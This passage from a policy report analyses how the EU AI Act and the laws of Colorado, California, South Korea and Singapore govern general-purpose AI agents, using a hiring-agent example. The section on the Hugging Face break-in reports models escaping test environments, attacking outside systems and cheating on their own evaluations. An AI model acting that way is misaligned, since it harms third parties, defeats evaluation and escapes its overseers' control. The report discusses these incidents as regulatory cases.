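- **Sources of risk.** Signatories consider whether a model can act autonomously and plan over long periods, which tools it can reach, how closely people oversee it, and how it interacts with other AI systems.
- **Testing.** They evaluate the model with tools and supporting software like those it will have in real use. A model company that knows its customers build office agents should test the model in a similar setup.
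- **Safeguards.** The Code's examples include techniques for making groups of agents safer, such as ways to identify them, dedicated communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents.

These duties help the agent company indirectly, since a model that resists manipulation is a better basis for any product. But they do not give the company the test results. Signatories report in detail to the AI Office and publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

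Article 55 does not cover how an agent ranks one employer's 200 applicants. An unfair ranking can keep someone from getting a job, but it is not a large-scale harm that spreads through many products. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination in recruitment is not among them, although signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

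A small bias in a widely used model could become such a risk without any employer noticing. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equal qualifications apply for a job, and the agent invites six men and four women to interview. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to men more than a third of the time, so the employer has no reason to suspect bias. If the pattern held across 1,000 employers using the same model, 6,000 men and 4,000 women would get interviews, and chance could not explain the difference. The model company is best placed to look for such a pattern, for example by testing the model on matched CVs, but the Act does not clearly require it to.

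### How the legislators divided the burden

The European Parliament wanted to put more of the burden on model companies. The position it adopted on 14 June 2023 would have required the makers of all foundation models, not only the most powerful, to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have had to check their training data for bias, test the model with the help of independent experts, register it in an EU database, and give companies that built on it extensive documentation and clear instructions.

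The Parliament also proposed a ban on unfair contract terms. An unfair term would not have bound a small firm or start-up if a larger company had imposed it in a contract for tools, services or components of a high-risk system. Examples included terms that excluded liability for gross negligence or passed on the larger company's fines under the Act.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise of December 2023 required documentation for all GPAI models and risk management only for those with systemic risk. The final text dropped the ban on unfair terms. Article 25(4) instead allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for contracts, which a supplier with a strong bargaining position can decline to use.

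### Who should carry more of it now?

Suppliers can argue that open-ended duties could spread the high-risk rules to ordinary digital services. Schnurr warns that suppliers with many customers could face a flood of speculative requests, and that some may refuse to sell to high-risk providers at all, including in medicine. The proposed remedy is guidance that lets a provider request only what it needs for a specific duty, and ask for more about components that strongly affect the system's risks. The agent company could then ask a model company for a lot of information and a calendar supplier for very little. This limit would benefit Microsoft, one of the companies behind the paper series, but it is still reasonable.

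Small agent companies have the opposite worry, that they can't renegotiate their suppliers' standard terms. Most of the agents in the 2025 index ran on models from a few large companies. Schnurr accepts that unequal power and information may make voluntary agreements fail, especially after a serious incident, when the parties have most reason to blame each other. The paper suggests that guidance, and sometimes mechanisms beyond contracts, may then be needed. It does not propose reviving the ban on unfair terms, which would address the imbalance more directly.

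An earlier CERRE paper, *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), goes further on the period after sale. It acknowledges that making one company mainly responsible before sale avoids duplicated work, but argues that rigid roles are counterproductive once a product is in use and unforeseen harms appear. Accountability, it argues, should then extend across the whole value chain. For the employer in Version C, that could mean at least a warning about known faults, which the agent company could easily send to all its customers.

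Civil society groups mostly want more from model companies. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for the non-profit The Future Society, Staes-Polet argues that duties should apply along the whole chain, but model companies bear a particular responsibility because of their resources and technical expertise. The Future Society is also among the groups behind an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that calls for full enforcement of the rules on powerful models. The letter objects that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, for example on evaluation results, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

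Model companies' expertise is a good reason to make them disclose what they know, but a weaker one for making them responsible for the finished agent. A model company can test whether its model treats two identical CVs differently, once for all its customers. It cannot know that the agent company told the agent to prefer recent experience, or that an employer's job description asks for a qualification that few women in the region hold. Deployers have an interest in both kinds of information because they have to explain rejections to applicants, but Articles 25(4) and 53 give rights only to providers. A deployer receives instructions for use from the agent company, and learns what the model company disclosed only if the agent company passes it on.

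## Who enforces the rules, and who pays for harm?

If the office agent treats applicants unfairly, a public authority can investigate and fine the companies involved, and some applicants can sue for compensation. Which authority acts depends partly on who made the model inside the agent. The right to compensation comes almost entirely from laws other than the AI Act.

### Which authority supervises whom

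National market surveillance authorities enforce the high-risk rules. *Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for GPAI models, which it does through its AI Office. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems that EU institutions use, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

Article 75 moves some AI systems from the national authorities to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 75* page gives the text as amended in July 2026, under which the AI Office alone supervises:

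- systems based on a GPAI model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system
- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services

Even when one company made both the model and the system, national authorities remain responsible for four kinds of system: those related to products under the Annex I laws, those for critical infrastructure, those for the administration of justice, and those that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide "insofar as" they fall under Article 74(6). The last condition is puzzling because Article 74(6) deals only with financial supervision. Recruitment systems are not among the four.

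| | Separate model and agent companies | One company makes both |
|---|---|---|
| Model | AI Office | AI Office |
| Office agent | National authority | AI Office |
| Employer as deployer | National authority | National authority |
| Employer that has become the provider | National authority | Probably the national authority |

If the companies are separate, a national authority supervises the agent company. Under Article 75(2), which the Omnibus left unchanged, if the authority suspects a breach, it must evaluate the office agent together with the AI Office and inform the other authorities. Article 75(2) applies according to what deployers can do with a system, so it seems to cover even Version C of the office agent, whose documents exclude hiring.

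If the national authority cannot finish its investigation without information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for that information under Article 75(3). The AI Office enforces access and must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

If one company makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office supervises that company while a national authority supervises the employer. Suppose the agent again puts every applicant with a scanned CV at the bottom of the list. The national authority can ask why the recruiter did not read a sample of the rejected applications, but only the AI Office can order the company to fix the agent. The national authority can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will investigate. The employer could fill many jobs using the faulty agent in that time. However, the same fault would probably affect employers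 in every EU country, so one investigation by the AI Office is better than 27 national ones.

It is less clear who enforces the rules if the employer overrides Version C's exclusions and becomes the provider. An employer that had nothing to do with the model should answer to its national authority, because recital 31 of the Omnibus limits the AI Office's competence to providers and deployers within the same corporate group and leaves other deployers to national authorities. But on a literal reading the AI Office might remain in charge, since one company still developed both the model and the agent.

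A different rule applies to AI built into designated online platforms, which comes under the AI Office no matter who made the model. PPC Land, a news site on advertising technology, lists LinkedIn among these platforms. A ranking agent built into LinkedIn would therefore come under the AI Office even if LinkedIn licensed the model from an unrelated company.

### Powers and fines

According to *Regulating AI Agents*, national authorities can demand documentation and datasets, obtain source code under certain conditions, inspect premises without notice, buy products to take them apart, and have a system withdrawn from the market.

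The Omnibus gave the AI Office the same general powers over the systems it supervises and set out some of them in detail. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company obstructs them. But they can inspect only premises in the EU, so the AI Office would have to rely on information requests and fines against a company whose offices are all in California. The AI Office can also accept a company's commitments, make them binding and close the case.

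For models, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access evaluators can demand. This access may include a model's source code and weights and can match that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so the company cannot watch the tests. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

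The Act sets these maximum fines, as an amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties of GPAI model providers | €15 million or 3% |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

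Small and medium-sized companies pay at most the lower of the two figures for breaches of the rules on AI systems. Since July 2026, the same limit has applied to slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps, except for banned practices. For an agent company with 400 employees and a turnover of €60 million, the Omnibus cut the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules from €15 million to €1.8 million.

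A company with a turnover of €20 billion that both makes the model and sells the agent would face a maximum fine of €600 million. The AI Office could also impose periodic payments to force it to comply. PPC Land puts the ceiling on these payments at 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for this company.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority, or to the AI Office if that office supervises the system. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

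The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced guidance on the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents and gave August 2026 as its start. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The later date is right in practice because the Omnibus postponed the classification rules, and no system legally counts as high-risk until they apply. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73 by name. According to the bank, the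 draft guidance explains how to judge whether a system caused an incident and when a provider becomes aware of one.

The ranking agent's most likely serious incident is discrimination. If scanned CVs come mainly from older applicants, rejecting every scanned CV may breach EU equality law, and the agent company would have to report it. But the company will usually learn of the fault only if the employer notices it and passes it on.

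*Regulating AI Agents* raises a further problem with causation, since an agent's harmful result may come from the model, a tool and the customer's settings together. It also finds that providers must investigate a serious incident but have no specific duty to send the results to the authority.

Providers of models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

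### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Two models escaped from a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic later said that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

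Even if the high-risk rules had been in force, they would not have covered these agents, because nobody had given the agents a task on the Annex III list and OpenAI did not intend its models to attack anyone. The rules for models with systemic risk fit better because they require providers to assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. It first used the power later that month, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On 11 September, a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests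 about the break-ins. Uuk reports that the questions cover the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and any changes to the companies' safety practices.

On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

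A case would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a lot may depend on whether the models were already on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. The companies' best argument is the wording of the exemption, while the Commission's is that an attack on another company's live systems is no longer research.

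### Do the authorities have enough people?

*Regulating AI Agents* reports that the AI Office had 125 employees in six units in late 2025, against a target of 140. The independent experts who led the drafting of the GPAI Code of Practice wanted 200 people working on the Act, 100 of them in the AI safety unit. According to Stan, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026.

The study attributes part of the shortage to slow recruitment and part to pay.

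| Employer | Base pay for senior technical staff |
|---|---|
| AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies in Europe | $241,000 to $422,000 |

EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries, which narrows the gap in take-home pay. But take-home pay at the AI Office is still well below that at the British institute, which is also a public body. The study also finds no clear plan for how the AI Office will get the computing power it needs to test the strongest models.

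The comparison with METR is less convincing. The study notes that METR has 30 employees for one kind of risk alone and concludes that the AI Office is too small to cover every kind. But the AI Office doesn't have to do every test itself. It can appoint outside experts and make a company explain its own results, though it must judge for itself whether those results are good enough.

National authorities will supervise most agents, and their capacity is harder to assess. Each country had to name its authorities by August 2025, but the work ran late. A German draft law of September 2025 planned 100 full-time posts for the national body. In August 2026, EUbusiness still wrote that effective enforcement depended on countries naming their authorities and funding them properly. The Omnibus requires adequate resources for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't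 guarantee funding.

These numbers matter more because companies do most of the checking themselves, against standards from committees in which, as *Regulating AI Agents* notes, industry has most of the seats. The study cites a March 2023 analysis in which analysts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The share is probably lower now, since the final Act and the draft classification guidelines came later. The study also cites concerns that American companies had too much influence on the Code, but the article it cites for this shares an author with the study, so it is not independent support.

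Authorities with few inspectors depend heavily on complaints. Anyone can complain to the national authority about a suspected breach, or to the AI Office if it supervises the system. A rejected job applicant may not know which one to contact, because few job advertisements name the model's maker. The AI Office can forward a complaint to the national authority with the applicant's consent.

PPC Land points out that complainants must give their name on the AI Office's forms, and that the company they complain about can get access to the file. This could deter an agent company from complaining about the model company it depends on. Only people with a professional connection to a provider, such as its employees, can report anonymously.

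### Who can sue, and what they must prove

Fines go to the public budget, not to the people an agent has harmed. The AI Act gives individuals no right to sue for compensation, as *Regulating AI Agents* notes, so they have to seek it under other laws.

| Who claims, and for what | Against whom | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| An older applicant, for discrimination | The employer | Facts that suggest discrimination |
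| An applicant, for unlawful use of personal data | The employer, or the agent company for its own breaches | A breach, harm and a causal link |
| A person whose private files the agent destroys | The agent company or the maker of a faulty component | A defect, harm and a causal link |
| The employer, for its own losses | The agent company | A breach of contract and the loss |

**Discrimination.** EU equality directives give applicants the most useful claim. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate, or justify the difference in treatment. The applicant does not have to explain how the model works, but finding those facts is hard. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right under these directives to know whether the employer hired someone else, although a court may count a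 refusal to give any information against the employer. From December 2027, the explanation that applicants can demand under Article 86 of the AI Act should help them find such facts.

Compensation is often modest. German law, for example, limits it to three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job anyway. An applicant whose scanned CV the agent could not read may get nothing, unless the fault mainly affects a protected group. That applicant might still have a claim under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation, for instance if the employer let the agent reject people without real human involvement.

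**Product liability.** The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI and cloud software. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive hardly helps rejected applicants, because it covers only three kinds of harm to individuals:

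- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless people use it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work

According to recital 24 of the Product Liability Directive, financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. A rejected job applicant has usually lost the chance of a salary, which is financial loss. Hugging Face could not use the directive either, because only natural persons can claim under it.

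But suppose the agent tidies the recruiter's calendar and deletes family photos attached to private appointments. The recruiter could sue the agent company as the manufacturer. The model company would also be liable if a defect in its model made the agent defective. The calendar supplier would be liable if the defect was in its own software. The agent company would not normally be responsible for a faulty calendar that the employer chose, because under recital 18 a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible.

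The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It must presume a defect if the company fails to do so, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the recruiter only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Good logs will therefore make it easier for an agent company to defend itself.

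**The withdrawn AI Liability Directive.** In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, for fault-based claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people who already had a claim but could not find out how the agent worked. They now depend on each country's ordinary rules of evidence. It would not have given rejected applicants a new right, since national law would still have decided which losses count.

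**The employer's own losses.** An employer that has compensated applicants can try to recover the money from the agent company, but as a business it has to rely mainly on its contract. If it paid 20 applicants €5,000 each and the contract limited the agent company's liability to one year's fees of €30,000, the employer would bear the other €70,000 itself, unless national law overrode the limit.

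## How do laws outside the EU treat general agents?

An employer could use the same office agent in Denver, Los Angeles, Seoul and Singapore and face different rules in each city. Colorado and California regulate automated decisions about people, South Korea regulates "high-impact" AI, and Singapore has published voluntary guidance specifically for agents. The four differ in what triggers a duty, who has it, and what happens when someone uses a general tool for a sensitive task such as hiring. In the EU, all three depend heavily on how the provider describes its product.

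### Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in May 2024, was the American law that most resembled the EU's AI Act. It classed an AI system as high-risk if the system made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. Such decisions significantly affected a person's access to things such as a job, a loan, housing or health care. The law divided duties between developers, who build or substantially modify a system, and deployers, who use it. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the system.

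A general chat tool was not high-risk if it came with a use policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. An employer that used a chatbot to rank applicants would therefore have been using a high-risk system, even if the vendor had a suitable policy.

Colorado's original AI rules never took effect. The legislature postponed them to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first "was pretty aggressive". According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the new law omits the old one's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. It focuses on telling people about decisions that went against them.

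The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, eleven months before the EU's duties for recruitment systems begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay that start. Davis Polk says the start also depends on the state finishing its implementing rules in time, but the Act does not include that condition. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* invited comments on the draft rules until 26 October.

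### What triggers the duties in Colorado

The new law covers "automated decision-making technology", which is software that processes personal data and produces output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. The Act lists ranking as one way output can do this.

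The recruiter's ranking of 200 applicants therefore triggers the duties if it helps to determine who gets an interview, but planning a business trip does not. The Act also treats routine scheduling and the "communication of decisions" as low-stakes, so sending the 190 rejections is not a consequential decision, although the ranking behind them is. A tool that only summarises or organises applications for a person to review is also exempt, as long as it doesn't score, rank or recommend anyone in a way that influences the outcome.

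It is hard to prove that the ranking influenced the outcome when a recruiter made the final decision. The state's interim draft rules of 6 October would therefore presume influence if the output was about the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the agent would trigger the presumption, and a more accurate agent would trigger it more often.

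The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information about the applicant. It is reasonable to make the employer produce this evidence because only the employer has it. If the recruiter read 30 of the rejected applications without looking at the ranking, the employer might rebut the presumption for those 30 people, but it could hardly do so for the other 160.

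### Who has the duties in Colorado

Most duties fall on the deployer, here the employer. It must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the decision and the agent's role in it. The applicant can then ask for instructions on correcting wrong data and for a review by a trained person with authority to change the result, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The employer must keep records for three years, much longer than the EU Act's minimum for logs.

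The developer must give deployers documentation on intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and proper use, and notify them of material updates. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the technology for consequential decisions. Version B of the office agent meets that condition because it is advertised for shortlisting, which is enough even though its terms forbid that use. Version C doesn't meet it because it excludes hiring throughout.

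Version A, the agent "for any office task", is harder to classify. Colorado has no equivalent of the Commission's draft presumption about broadly marketed systems, so the agent company could argue that it never marketed the agent for hiring. Vague marketing may therefore be an advantage in Colorado.

An agent company usually depends on its model supplier for some of this information. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a first draft dated 11 August, addresses this through the role of "midstream developer". Its example is a company that builds an application on other companies' language models and sells it to customers, who add their own data. If the company sells the application for consequential decisions, it must obtain the documentation for the covered components as far as possible and pass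 it on. This gives the employer a route to the model company's information that the EU Act does not give deployers. The details may still change. The department asked for comments on responsibilities when employers rely on AI that a vendor operates, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*.

An employer that overrides Version C's exclusions does not become a developer in Colorado, because the definition leaves out companies that develop and use the technology only for internal purposes. It keeps a deployer's duties, whereas in the EU it would take on a provider's. The Colorado duties are lighter but could still be hard to meet. Under the August draft, a deployer breaks the law if it cannot accurately explain the main reasons why the technology influenced a decision against someone. Without documentation from the agent company, the employer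 might be unable to give 190 people an adequate explanation.

A rejected applicant cannot sue under the new law, but can still sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. In those suits, courts divide fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the technology as the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for.

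Only the attorney general enforces the new duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. The legislature assumed that the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post and provided $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year. Many employers could ignore the notices without much risk of an investigation.

### General chat tools under a use policy

The 2026 law also excludes general chat tools, but under different conditions. The tool must communicate in ordinary language to provide information, recommendations or other content, and its use policy must prohibit using its output in consequential decisions. The exclusion does not apply if anyone has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the tool for such decisions.

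Version C seems to qualify for the exclusion until the recruiter asks it to rank applicants. The wording supports counting the employer's intentions as well as the vendor's, because the exclusion refers to use intended "by a person", while the liability provisions refer to what is intended "by the developer". An employer is a person, so an employer that configures the agent to rank applicants ends the exclusion for that use. If only the vendor's intentions counted, the agent would remain excluded and the employer would have no duties, even while it rejected 190 people. The agent may not fit the exclusion anyway, because it also operates a mailbox and a calendar.

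CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that the words "configured" and "intended" leave vendors of general tools unsure of their legal position, since customers may use the tools for such decisions on their own. It asked the state to confirm that a general prohibition in the terms of service satisfies the condition on use policies. Customers' independent use is less of a problem than it seems, because a vendor that never offered its tool for these decisions has no documentation duty even if the exclusion does not apply.

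### California regulates the business that decides

California's rules on automated decisions, made under the state's consumer privacy law, also apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares them with Colorado's. California's rules cover "significant decisions" on finance, housing, education, employment and health care. The duties fall on the business that uses the software for the decision, so the vendor's sales pages and exclusions do not affect whether that business is covered.

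The trigger is narrower than Colorado's, because the software must replace or substantially replace human decision-making. That happens when a business uses the output to make the decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse it together with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

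If the recruiter reads every application with the ranking beside it and can overrule the agent, the California rules do not apply. Colorado's rules still could, because the ranking may be a material influence on the decision. If the recruiter invites the top ten and never looks at the rest, both states' rules apply. A recruiter who reads 30 of the 190 applications falls in between, since nobody reviewed the other 160 rejections.

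A covered employer must notify applicants when or before it collects the information the agent will process. The notice explains how the agent works, what the human's role is, and how the employer would decide without the agent. Applicants can later ask how the agent processed their information, what it produced and how the employer used the result. Normally they can also opt out, or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

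In hiring, an employer does not have to offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the software solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and if the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A fixed skills test fits this exception more easily than a general agent does. If the office agent marked applicants down for living more than an hour away, it would no longer be assessing ability alone. The employer would also need evidence that the agent works for this purpose, which its maker probably does not have if it never intended the agent for hiring.

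Many small employers are not covered because the privacy law applies only to companies that meet at least one of three thresholds: annual revenue above roughly $28 million, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's law has no minimum size and also covers non-profit organisations.

### South Korea regulates AI businesses

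South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act's strictest rules on particular uses apply to high-impact AI, which the law firm Cooley (2026) summarises as AI that significantly affects human life, safety or fundamental rights. Article 2 lists the areas covered, including hiring and loan screening. The government can add other areas by presidential decree, without a new act of parliament, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation from Georgetown University's research centre CSET.

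The duties fall on "AI business operators", which either develop and supply AI or use such AI to offer products or services. Cooley points out that these roles do not match the EU's, since a provider or a deployer could be either kind of operator. In the running example, the model company is most naturally the developer, and the agent company is the business that uses the developer's AI to offer a product. Operators must check in advance whether their AI is high-impact. If it is, they must tell users, manage its risks, arrange human oversight, and be able to explain its results as far as technically possible.

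The employer is probably neither kind of operator, because it bought a finished product to use in its own office. That fits the Act's separate definition of a user, and users do not have the duties for high-impact AI. South Korea's Act may therefore place no duty on the company that rejects the applicants, which is the opposite of the Californian approach. An employer that built a ranking service on the agent and offered it to others would be an operator.

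It is unclear how the Act applies when a customer uses a general agent for hiring. The definition of high-impact AI concerns AI used in a listed area, so an agent is not high-impact just because it has a broad range of abilities. But the agent company has to check whether its product is high-impact before it knows what customers will do with it. This is easy for Version B, because the company advertises it for hiring. Version C's maker would have a good argument that hiring was not part of its product, and if that argument succeeded, nobody might have the duties for high-impact AI. IAPP finds that the Act gives little detail on which companies in the supply chain each requirement covers. The decree and the science ministry's guidelines clarify much of this, but the guidelines are not binding.

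### Singapore starts from what an agent can do

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on the day the Korean Act took effect. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026) presents it as guidance for companies on deploying agents responsibly. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, wrote the framework and updated it on 20 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

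The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks at the start, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. A company following the first part considers which data and tools an agent can reach, how independently it works, and whether anyone can reverse its actions, then restricts the agent accordingly. For the office agent, that could mean read-only access to the applicant mailbox and a recruiter's approval before any rejection goes out.

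Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI has no list of regulated uses and no equivalent of "high-risk" status. Hiring matters in the framework because mistakes there are serious. To follow it, an employer that connected an agent to its applicant mailbox would have to reconsider the agent's limits, whatever the vendor had written. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the guidance covers companies that build their own agents and those that buy them. Following it is voluntary, although companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A rejected applicant would have to rely on other law, even if the employer had ignored every recommendation.

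### The recruiter's request under the four regimes

The table covers a case in which the employer is large enough for California's rules to apply and the recruiter invites the top ten applicants without reading the other applications.

| | Does the ranking trigger duties? | Version B: the agent company advertises shortlisting | Version C: the agent company excludes hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Yes | Employer gives notice, explanations and a chance of review; agent company supplies documentation | Employer has the same duties; agent company has none |
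| California | Yes | Employer gives notice and access to information, and offers an opt-out or appeal unless the hiring exception applies | Same as Version B |
| South Korea | Yes for Version B, unclear for Version C | Agent company manages risks, oversight and explanations; employer probably has no duties | Possibly nobody has duties |
| Singapore | No, the guidance is voluntary | Guidance recommends limits, approvals and testing | Same as Version B |

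Singapore's framework is voluntary, but it depends least on the vendor's description of an agent, because a company can examine the agent's permissions without reading the vendor's sales material.

Of the binding laws, California's depends least on how the agent is described. The agent company cannot change the employer's position by rewriting its terms, and the employer cannot use a slogan as an excuse. But the duties fall on the employer, which knows less than the agent company about how the agent works. Unlike in the EU, the agent company does not have to show that its ranking is accurate before the first sale, so a fault could affect applicants at hundreds of employers before any of them noticed it. Employers also have a reason to add a recruiter who meets the three conditions only on paper, because proper human involvement removes the duties entirely.

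Colorado's duties for employers depend almost as little on the vendor's description of the agent as California's do, and they apply even when a recruiter makes the final choice. Colorado uses the description only to determine the vendor's duties. Employers that buy an agent for its advertised purpose therefore get some help from its maker, which makes Colorado's compromise more useful to applicants than California's. When the maker has excluded hiring, both laws have the same weakness, because the employer has to explain a ranking it may not understand.

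## Should use-case rules be kept, supplemented or replaced?

Colorado, California and South Korea, like the EU, regulate AI by what people use it for, attaching duties to decisions such as hiring and lending. Lawyers, researchers and companies disagree about whether this approach suits agents. Some would keep the rules as they are or add to them, while others would apply them to different companies or cut them back. Several writers support parts of more than one position.

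### Leave the rules as they are

The argument for keeping the present rules is that harm to people arises from how a system is used. An agent can do little harm when it only finds documents on a company's own server, but it can deprive people of jobs when it ranks applicants badly. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) compares uses from document retrieval to self-driving vehicles and concludes that the risk depends mainly on the context. It also finds that an agent's risks in human resources mirror those of other AI.

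Defenders of use-case rules add that the law already covers agents. The European Commission treats agents as AI systems. Nannini and colleagues find that the existing framework addresses the risks of agents in principle, but think that applying it to them requires dedicated analysis.

The Commission can also change the list of high-risk uses in Annex III without a new law. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, it can add a use that falls within one of the annex's eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. The criteria suit agents well because they include how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it and how easily its results can be reversed. Parliament and the Council can block the change. The Commission can also delete a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as overall protection does not fall. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires it to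 review the list every year.

Suppose a letting agency asks the office agent to rank 40 applicants for a flat. Colorado and California regulate housing decisions, but Annex III does not mention private tenancies. The ranking is therefore high-risk only if the agent scores people's creditworthiness. One of Annex III's eight areas is access to essential services, which plausibly include rented homes, so the Commission could probably add tenant screening itself.

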